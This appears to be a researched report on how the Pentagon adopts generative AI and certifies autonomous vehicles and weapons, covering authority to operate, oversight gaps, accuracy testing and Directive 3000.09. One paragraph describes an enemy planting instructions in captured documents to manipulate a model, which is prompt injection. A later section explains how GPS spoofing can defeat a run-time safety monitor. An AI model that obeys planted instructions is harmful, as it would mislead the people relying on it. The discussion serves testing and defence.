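According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, the commercial models on the Pentagon's portal, GenAI.mil, have all cleared Level 5. This addresses the risk that a soldier will paste a supply plan into an ordinary chatbot account, which sends it to a company's servers, where the military can't get it back. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that data on GenAI.mil stay inside the Pentagon's environment and that the companies do not train models on them.

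### How an official grants authority to operate

A cloud service with the right impact level still needs an authority to operate on the particular network, signed by an official who accepts the security risk. The usual steps are:

1. The program office describes the system and rates how much harm would follow if an intruder read its data, altered them or shut it down.
2. Security engineers choose controls to match that rating from a federal catalogue.
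3. The office and its supplier put the controls in place. For a cloud service, the supplier's existing authorization already covers many of them.
4. An independent assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses.
5. The office writes a dated plan for fixing any weaknesses that remain.
6. The authorizing official reads all this and grants the authority, grants it with conditions, allows testing only, or refuses.
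7. The office monitors the system and returns to the official after a significant change, or after about three years.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say a single authorization takes 12 to 18 months. Jordan Kane is a former adviser to Congress and the Pentagon, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a wait of under six months. Congress has written into law that one service should accept another's authorization, but the second service often repeats the whole review.

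The assessor examines one fixed configuration. If a company releases a new model every two months and the review takes a year, five or six newer versions will have come out by the time the official approves it. The Pentagon announced a more automated procedure in September 2025, but the survey suggests it had not yet shortened the wait.

### What the signature leaves untested

Security engineers say data have "integrity" if nobody has altered them without permission. If a model invents an Army regulation and cites it by number, no intruder has altered anything, so an authorizing official has no reason to object. An assessor could test every control on the list without asking the model any questions about its intended work.

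How often models invent things depends heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry quote results from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, in which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions and made up answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time. Those models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates. But the threefold spread on one type of question shows why an official can't assume one error rate for every job.

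The authority also covers the software and not the people who use it. Those people may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with less checking than it deserves. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board later found that operators had no way to question the system's output when its assumptions stopped holding. The Patriot had been tested for decades. A language model may encourage more trust than a radar display does, because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

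An impact level reflects how sensitive the data is, not how much harm a mistake could do. Asking a model whether a bridge can carry a tank may involve no sensitive data, but a wrong answer could drown the crew. The stakes are highest in targeting, where Pentagon doctrine requires staff to identify a target positively, weigh the likely harm to civilians and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. An authority to operate does not show that a model helps with any of these steps.

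### From ChatGPT to GenAI.mil

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public |
| June 2024 | The Air Force Research Laboratory opens its own chatbot, NIPRGPT |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil with a version of Google's Gemini; the Air Force closes NIPRGPT |
| February 9, 2026 | The Pentagon announces that ChatGPT will join; the portal has 1.1 million users |
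| July 2, 2026 | The portal has almost 1.7 million users |
| August 31, 2026 | ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government join Gemini |

The first general permission to use large language models on military networks came in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was not permitted until three years and nine months after its release. The Air Force's NIPRGPT was available after 18 months, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that it had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 before it closed. But the Air Force ran it as a pathfinder, or experiment, so it did not end the lag.

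OpenAI had a partnership with the Pentagon from 2025, and its *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT's deployment on the GenAI.mil platform on February 9, but the launch came 203 days later. In June a manager at the company still expected it in early July, pending certification at Level 5, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) attributes the addition to "months of security testing". The test results do not appear to be public. The Department of War's launch release gave the product's security level and the work it supports (planning, policy, logistics and administration), but no measure of how often its answers are right.

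Anthropic's Claude was also due to join the portal, but a contract dispute stopped it. Anthropic wanted terms preventing the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose, then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal district judge ruled the designation illegal, but the litigation continued. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge.

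By July, more than half of the 3 million people with access to the GenAI.mil portal had tried it (Breaking Defense 2026; Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). This shows that the Pentagon can distribute software quickly, but it is weak evidence that the software helps, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told every member of the department to log in and use it daily (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The user count doesn't distinguish people who logged in once to obey from people who save an hour a day.

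### The 30-day rule

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy issued by the renamed Department of War (2026). He directed the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's AI work, to arrange with vendors for the newest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline would also be a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Commanders do not have to adopt the models by then.

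Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. He listed authority to operate, testing and certification among the obstacles to eliminate. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that in a speech that month he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

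The board cannot waive requirements set by law, but the law on operational testing covers only major weapons programs. Most of the testing a language model would need is required only by Pentagon policy, if at all, and the board can waive that.

ChatGPT took 203 days, which was far from the Pentagon's target in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair because a company's first service needs contracts and a new accreditation. Once OpenAI's service was running at Level 5, adding a newer model should have been much quicker.

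In June the President extended the policy to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 requires deployment within a month, but its published text has no such deadline, and the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's strategy.

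The June memorandum also has a section on assurance, which requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to be tested accordingly. The President gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. He also asked for plans for a test range, if Congress provides the money, but he did not name an office to test each new model before people use it. Separately, he ordered an update of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

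### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

Kane and Chaudhry, citing a Washington Post report of March 4, 2026, write that US Central Command used Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, before the ban took effect. Officers reached the model through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence for targeting. Together, Claude and Maven generated and prioritized roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

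A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at the same time. If a proper review took one person half an hour, which is an invented figure, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working at any moment around the clock. A large headquarters can find that many, so the pace alone does not show that the review was careless. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour for Maven. At that rate, the same review would need 500 people at any moment, so either the reviews would have to be much shorter or the staff much larger.

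The only public accuracy figures predate the war. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures measure Maven's recognition of objects, such as vehicles in imagery, not Claude's handling of text. Maven may have improved a great deal since. Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody can say how many of its identifications in Iran were correct.

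One American strike in the campaign hit an Iranian school and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. This is a fair reading, but a language model that summarizes an outdated database will repeat its errors in confident prose, and a reviewer who sees only the summary will have a harder time noticing that the information is old.

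### Who checks the answers

The job of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division is to build trust in the Pentagon's AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) reviewed its work. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that only three of the division's ten authorized posts were filled in February. CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization.

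The council where the services share problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four services or agencies said that collaboration would have helped with difficulties they had during that time. The council still has no charter, so it could stop meeting again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

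GAO also asked ten components about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks. The Air Force complained that it could see too little of the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

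GAO cautions that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot represent the whole department, and the answers date from mid-2025, before GenAI.mil or the 30-day rule. The staffing figures are more recent and harder to discount. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to write the charter and address the division's staffing.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation might have done the work instead, but that office has only partly recovered from its 2025 staff cuts, according to Scanlon.

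### The case for speed

Hegseth wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His argument depends on how quickly the technology improves. If each generation of models makes fewer mistakes than the last, a review that delays a new model does harm, because soldiers get more wrong answers from the old one. Rivals such as China will not wait. In his memorandum, the President accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

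Waiting also does not keep people away from language models, because anyone with a phone can use one. The 80,000 people who joined NIPRGPT in three months wanted such a tool, and without it some of them would have used commercial chatbots and risked leaking data. Unofficial substitutes carry their own risks, as did the contact lenses that troops wore while they could not have laser surgery.

Most of the work GenAI.mil's models do is simple, such as drafting memos and filling out forms, and the person who asked can usually see whether the result is right. A 12-month review of a tool for travel claims is a waste. Because that review covers only security, shortening it loses no evidence about accuracy. Hegseth wants operators to try new models and report problems within days, which could produce more information about accuracy than the old procedure did.

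Some former officials see less of a break with the past than the rhetoric suggests. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives separate assessments of the June memorandum by Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, who oversaw emerging technology policy at the Pentagon. Nguyen thinks the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. Horowitz sees more continuity than change and approves of making commanders accountable for how they use AI, but he doubts that everyone will trust this administration to carry the policy out.

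### The case for testing first

Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many barriers, but object that it has done nothing comparable to build up the people, computers and methods that evaluation requires. They write that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". Because the Pentagon lacks its own tests, it relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models. It has also made having few restrictions a reason to choose a supplier, while it can't verify what any supplier delivers.

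The strongest argument for evaluation is that skipping it may slow adoption. Operators stop using a system they distrust, and they will distrust one that fails in ways nobody warned them about. The designers of the F-16's automatic pull-up worried that pilots would react the same way.

Kane and Chaudhry also fear that review will become a formality. They cite reporting by +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that about 10% of them, or 3,700 people, were marked in error, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person marked. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

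*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so lower thresholds for military AI could spread to systems the public uses.

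### Where the two sides differ

Supporters of faster adoption can reply that the critics' examples involve weapons and targeting, while nearly all the Pentagon's users are doing office work, and that Lavender and the Patriot were not language models. The critics can answer that Claude went from summarizing documents to ranking targets without any public evaluation in between, so a policy suited to office work may end up governing other uses. Competition with rivals is a reason for caution as well as speed, since a model that misleads its own side helps an opponent.

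There is little disagreement about authority to operate. Kane and Chaudhry want models that change often to receive provisional security approval by default, followed by continuous monitoring. They would keep accuracy evaluation as a separate check that no deadline can remove, and would not allow a model to be used for targeting until it has been compared with human analysts. Hegseth's strategy does not forbid such a check, but it lets the board waive it.

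A fast security review with no formal accuracy test seems reasonable for a tool that drafts memos, because its user checks the answers anyway. That reasoning fails where the user cannot easily see that an answer is wrong, which is normally the case in targeting and often in planning. Congress evidently wanted more evaluation. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, it authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a body to assign responsibility for AI oversight. By August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three, as well as its own July deadline for showing what its priority AI projects could do.

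### Testing a decision aid

A decision aid recommends or ranks options, but a person decides, so testing the software alone measures only part of the result. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, propose uplift studies. These compare people's results on the same task with and without the AI, much as a drug trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who don't.

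Suppose that an aid is right in a fraction a of cases. The operator catches and corrects a fraction c of its mistakes, but also wrongly overrules a fraction w of its correct answers. Together they are right in this fraction of cases:

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

In Maven's 2024 figures, the aid was right 60% of the time (a = 0.60) and analysts working alone were right 84% of the time. Even if operators never overruled a correct answer, they would have to catch 60% of the aid's mistakes to match their unaided accuracy (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84). If they caught only 20%, they would be right 68% of the time, which is worse than working without the aid. The aid might still be worth having if it let them search ten times as many images, so testers need to record speed as well as accuracy.

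The tasks in the test have to resemble the real ones. An aid that identifies 95% of genuine vehicles correctly but only half of the decoys would score about 94% on a test in which 2% of the objects are decoys. If an enemy made 30% of the objects decoys, the same aid would be right only 81.5% of the time, below the analysts' 84%. Jensen and Atalan found that only about 2% of recent benchmarking studies concern defense, and most of those cover cyberattacks and biosecurity. They suggest judging a model as one would a junior staff officer, by whether it understands the commander's intent and copes with ambiguity.

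Testers also have to attack the aid, because an enemy who knows that a model will read captured documents can plant one containing instructions for the model. This is called prompt injection. Ordinary use at home would almost never reveal this weakness, just as ordinary flying never revealed how easily an enemy could spoof a GPS receiver.

To measure overtrust, testers must give real operators some wrong advice while they work at the speed of a real campaign. Estimating the catch rate c to within about ten percentage points requires operators to face roughly 100 mistakes. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, that takes 2,000 cases, or 100 cases for each of 20 operators. Testers could save time by planting more mistakes, but operators who keep meeting errors become more alert, so the test would overstate how well they check.

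Each new version of the model can change all of these numbers, and an update that improves the model can make the team worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and its operators, who know its faults, catch 60% of its mistakes, so the pair is right 96% of the time. If a new version is right 95% of the time but the operators relax and catch only 10% of its mistakes, the pair drops to 95.5%. A test of the model alone would show only the improvement.

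Once the test tasks exist, a computer can retest the model itself in hours. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200 tasks per version, or roughly half as many if both versions answer the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones. A trial with 20 operators takes a few days, and a service could reserve it for updates that noticeably change the model's behavior. Most of this testing would fit within Hegseth's 30 days.

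Building the set of tasks takes longer because experienced analysts have to decide the right answer to each one, often from classified data. They also have to keep the answers from the companies, which could otherwise train their models on them. The 18th Airborne Corps evaluations show that an Army unit can make this kind of comparison. Kane and Chaudhry suggest that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already run classified evaluations, could do this work, and they want Congress to fund it so that the Pentagon no longer relies on companies to grade their own models.

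## Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and weapons

People can check a language model's answer before acting on it, but a driverless truck or self-guiding drone acts on its own, and its mistakes can kill people within seconds. Most of these machines now depend on software that engineers train on examples instead of programming with hand-written rules.

Driverless cars have carried paying passengers in American cities since 2020 without needing prior federal approval of their software. Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for learned software. Nobody outside the armed forces approves weapons, so militaries have no civilian approval to start from.

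### Software without written requirements

Under DO-178C, the civil standard for aircraft software, engineers start from a written requirement, such as "disconnect the autopilot if the two altitude sensors differ by more than 200 feet". They trace it to particular lines of code and write tests for it. An inspector can trace from requirement to code or from code to requirement, and will notice any code that serves no requirement.

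To build a camera system that can find a runway, engineers collect thousands of labeled pictures and adjust the numbers in a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions, until its answers match the labels. They do this because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather. The finished network may hold millions of numbers, and an inspector can't identify the ones that deal with fog.

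Measuring how many lines of code the tests have run doesn't help much with a neural network. The program that runs the network mostly repeats a few lines of arithmetic, so one photograph may exercise nearly all of them. The tester can report almost full coverage and still not know how the network will respond to a second photograph.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that engineers may be unable to describe learned behavior fully through requirements passed down from the whole system to its parts. It added that a model's behavior is inseparable from the data and training behind it. The FAA likewise warns engineers on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that they cannot rely on traditional design assurance for this technology.

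The military method of comparing configuration, usage and environment is also hard to apply to autonomous vehicles. Two trucks with identical parts and program code will behave differently if engineers trained their neural networks on different pictures, so the training data are part of the configuration. The environment that a certificate covers is, in effect, the range of conditions in those data. To find out whether the certificate holds in a sandstorm, a military service has to ask the company what conditions its training pictures show, and the company may regard that as a trade secret.

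Tracing requirements does not guarantee safety. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) says that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the DO-178 standards. That is true only if "failure" means departing from the requirements. The 737 MAX's software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous. Because Boeing had written it down, investigators could find the mistake.

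### The regulators' answers so far

EASA sorts AI in aviation by how much it leaves to people. The examples here are illustrations.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyzes information, with no link to a decision | Sorting maintenance records |
| 1 | Helps a person find information or decide | Suggesting a diversion airport |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Taxiing while a pilot watches |
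| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An uncrewed cargo flight |

EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a third version of its guidance, also as a proposal, in June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications prepare for Levels 1 and 2, which do not include full autonomy. They cover software trained on labeled or unlabeled data but not reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EASA will address that later. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

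EASA's guidance adds stages for data and training to the usual steps of writing requirements, building and testing. Applicants must declare the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent them, and quantify how well the model will perform on inputs it has never seen. EASA also warns regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and that operators may trust the software too much or too little.

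The FAA has a roadmap for AI safety in aircraft rather than specifications. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* describes its main distinction, between "learned" AI, which is fixed before it goes into service, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use and may weaken its initial safety record. Even for fixed software, the FAA expects assurance of every new version, which limits how often a company can release one.

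In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) cite work that fitted learned software into the conventional process up to level C, the level for failures that would sharply increase a crew's workload. One such program recognized runway signs. They write that the standard methods are not enough at the two more critical levels.

Christensen and colleagues' work on collision avoidance shows what a strong guarantee requires. ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, gets its advice from a table that lists the best maneuver for each combination of positions, speeds and headings. The raw table is hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Christensen and colleagues trained small neural networks to reproduce simplified versions of the table, and the best designs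 got at least 97% of the entries right.

They then checked the network against every entry in the table and stored the network's mistakes in a list of exceptions. The aircraft's computer checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. The combination matches the table at every point and takes up almost a thousand times less space than the table in one case and more than ten times less in the other.

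The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real encounters fall between them. The full tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the experiment. The main limit is that this approach needs a complete list of right answers before training begins. Engineers calculated one for collision avoidance, but none exists for driving through a village or telling a tank from a tractor.

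Levy and Perl propose a statistical method that needs no such table. It makes many small random changes to an input, records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On networks small enough for an exact count, the estimates were within 1% of the truth and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. If that means one percentage point, the method is good enough to compare two networks but far too coarse for a target of one failure in a billion hours. It also covers only random errors, and Levy and Perl make no claim about deliberate attacks, which an army would most want to know about.

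### Monitors that take over

Engineers can also accept that they will never fully understand a learned controller and add safeguards that they do understand. In run-time assurance, a small conventional program monitors the learned controller. If the aircraft is about to leave a safe region, the monitor switches control to a simple backup, which might only level the wings and climb. Engineers certify the monitor and the backup by the ordinary method.

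Suppose a learned controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to save the aircraft in one of every million such cases. The aircraft is then lost about once in a billion hours, which is the civil limit for catastrophic failures. Testers need only about 3,000 hours without a dangerous action to support the controller's rate. They can support the rate for the monitor and backup by analyzing their code, perhaps a few thousand lines.

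The monitor has to switch to the backup controller early enough for the backup to work. For example, a drone flying at 50 meters per second straight toward a boundary it must not cross has a turning radius of about 440 meters in a 30-degree bank. A one-second delay in switching uses another 50 meters, so the monitor has to take over more than 490 meters before the boundary. If an enemy fakes the GPS signal so that the drone appears 500 meters farther back than it is, the drone will be outside before the monitor reacts. Because the monitor depends on accurate sensor data, it should not share sensors with the controller it checks.

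The F-16's automatic pull-up applies run-time assurance to a human pilot, and the same device could monitor software. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American research project, assessed run-time assurance along with other techniques but still recommends new standards and certification processes written for AI.

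Monitors work well for dangers a simple program can detect by measuring height, speed, distance or fuel, but they don't help much with recognition. A simple certified program can't decide whether the vehicle ahead is an ambulance, and if it could, the neural network would be unnecessary. Recognition errors are among the most dangerous a weapon can make.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the best-known safety record of any learned system that acts without a person. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

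Chance can't explain a gap that large. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, a round number for illustration, they would have had 1,080 over the whole distance, compared with about 194 for Waymo's cars. Random variation in a count of 194 is roughly 27 either way, so the reduction would be between about 79% and 85%. The result depends more on which human drivers are used for comparison than on chance.

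The record shows less about deaths, which are much rarer. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about three in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo had none, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles by the rule of three, barely below the national average.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets, where its cars give more than half a million rides a week.

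The closure is consistent with the 82%. Most of the 270 million miles behind that figure were driven on ordinary streets, so a few cars in a closed lane barely change it. But several cars made the same mistake, as one would expect of vehicles that run the same software, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. An army that put one program in every truck would have to plan for a whole convoy failing together.

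### What the record tells an army

Waymo's record is good evidence for similar military driving, such as soldiers' driving on bases and public roads at home. GAO counted 3,753 non-combat accidents with Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles in fiscal years 2010 to 2019, which killed 123 service members. It found that inattentive drivers, lapses in supervision and poor training were common causes. If learned software prevented most such accidents, even an imperfect version would save lives every year, and delaying its use for testing would mean more deaths.

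Waymo's driving record provides very little evidence of how its cars would perform off the road. Waymo maps its service areas in detail before it carries passengers, and its cars compare what they sense with the map. An army crosses fields, riverbeds and rubble-filled streets that nobody has mapped since the last bombardment. Most roads in a war zone resemble the closed freeway lane, where the map was out of date and people were directing traffic by improvised means.

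Jamming can block a driverless truck's GPS, although a truck with good sensors can navigate without it for a while. It can also cut the link to the remote helpers that a driverless vehicle asks for guidance when it meets something confusing. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo said the cars had sent so many requests for confirmation that answers came late. These delays happened without an attack on the network, and a jammer could cut the link completely.

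In 2023, protesters in San Francisco tricked robotaxis into stopping and staying put by placing traffic cones on their hoods. This was a nuisance, but stopping is usually the safest response when a driverless car can't interpret its surroundings. In an ambush, a truck that stops becomes a target. The simple backup that a monitor switches to can be "pull over and wait" in a taxi, but it needs a different design in a combat zone, and civilian driving will not have tested that design.

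An enemy would also look for ways to confuse the software and use them everywhere, since a trick that works on one truck works on all of them until the developers release an update. The 270 million miles contain almost no evidence about such attacks, just as the civil GPS record contained almost none about spoofing.

### Three million hours, and then an update

To show with 95% confidence that its driverless trucks have a certain serious failure less than once per million hours, an army needs about three million hours without that failure, by the rule of three. If the failure occurs once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

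At an average of 20 miles per hour, three million hours is 60 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than four times that far. An army with 1,000 driverless trucks, each driving 500 hours a year, would need six years to drive three million hours, and an army with 100 trucks would need 60.

A software update may reset the count of test hours to zero. With conventional code, an engineer can often show that a change to the radio display doesn't affect the braking code, so most of the earlier test evidence remains valid. Retraining a neural network can change every number in it, so no part is obviously unaffected. If a company released a retrained version every month and an army wanted three million new test hours for each, it would need about 4,100 trucks driving day and night.

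Waymo's 270 million miles come from a long series of software versions, so the total is evidence about how the company develops and checks software rather than about the version now on the road. It is reasonable to trust that process as long as each new version goes through the same checks, such as replaying recorded drives and simulating rare events. The FAA describes the same problem in its roadmap, quoted by Unmanned Airspace, where it writes that the frequency of updates "is constrained by the need to provide safety assurance of the update". The agency wants checks in proportion to the change.

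Test evidence can also go out of date when nobody has changed the software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, such as that a system will behave the same way next week. AI agents that remember past sessions and choose their own tools weaken all eight. Richard and colleagues suggest that officials keep revisiting the decision to field such a system, with a named owner and stated conditions under which the old test results expire. The paper is about headquarters software, but the same issue arises when an autonomous truck moves from a German forest to an Arabian desert.

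### The Army's driverless trucks

As with GPS, the American military paid for much of the early work on driverless vehicles. In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, and the best entry covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year. Google hired several of the competitors for the project that became Waymo.

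The Army wanted self-driving trucks most of all, because roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan killed so many soldiers in supply convoys. In January 2014 it demonstrated a convoy of them at Fort Hood, Texas. It then worked on a simpler arrangement called leader-follower, in which soldiers drive the first truck and the others follow it by themselves. The followers don't have to choose a route or judge whether the ground will bear their weight, since the lead truck has just crossed it. Soldiers tried out several dozen heavy cargo trucks equipped this way.

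In 2024 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose three companies to fit self-driving systems to the same kind of truck. As of late 2026, there seems to be no public record of the Army giving its units general permission to use driverless trucks. Congress's 2015 deadline passed with almost no progress. Meanwhile, Aurora began hauling freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025.

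The lag for trucks is still growing. It is about six years counting from the start of Waymo's public service, or under two counting from the start of driverless freight. The shorter figure is fairer to the Army, since robotaxis are poor evidence of how a loaded truck will perform. Most of the delay seems to have come before any civilian product existed, when the technology did not work well enough for civilian or military use.

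The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy does not cover unarmed vehicles such as these trucks. The Army only has to assess them under its ordinary safety rules, even though a cargo truck that runs over a crowd can kill more people than many weapons.

### The review that Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012, and its current published text is from 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

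A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone is semi-autonomous if an officer sends it to attack the six tanks in one orchard, and autonomous if the officer tells it to attack any tank of that model within 20 kilometers.

All these weapons must go through realistic testing, and some also need approval from senior officials. The examples are again illustrations.

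| Weapon | Senior review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank the gunner picked | No | A person chose the target |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | Local defense against equipment |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | Defense of a deployed uncrewed vessel |
| A jammer that picks which radars to jam | No | Neither lethal nor physical force, against equipment |
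| A drone that hunts for any tank of one model | Yes | The software chooses the target |
| A supervised gun that fires at people near a base | Yes | The targets are not equipment |

There is a good argument for exempting weapons that defend bases from the extra review, because nobody can approve each shot by hand when dozens of missiles arrive at once. But the exemption would cover Patriot batteries like those that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, one of the best-documented cases of deadly overtrust in a weapon's automation.

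Weapons that need the review go through it twice. The first time is before formal development, when the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will stay within a set time and area, or stop or ask an operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that there are plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.

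Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official. By then the weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Operators must have training and a display they can understand, and someone must be watching for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures. As a safety requirement, the tests must also show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something nobody intended.

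The directive sets no numerical standard like the FAA's one in a billion. It requires that unintended engagements stay at "acceptable levels" and notes that this does not mean never firing. A Pentagon official is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum reliability thresholds, but the directive doesn't specify them.

Updates matter for weapons as they do for trucks. After the first operational test, testers must check that critical safety features still work after every further change, using automated tools where possible. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures become substantially different, the weapon needs both senior approvals again. "Substantially" is open to interpretation, so an official in a hurry could decide that a retrained network needs new approvals or that it doesn't.

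The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often it has conducted the review. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet required the review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no program had met the conditions or any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was declining to discuss particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found it no more open.

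### The 2026 revision

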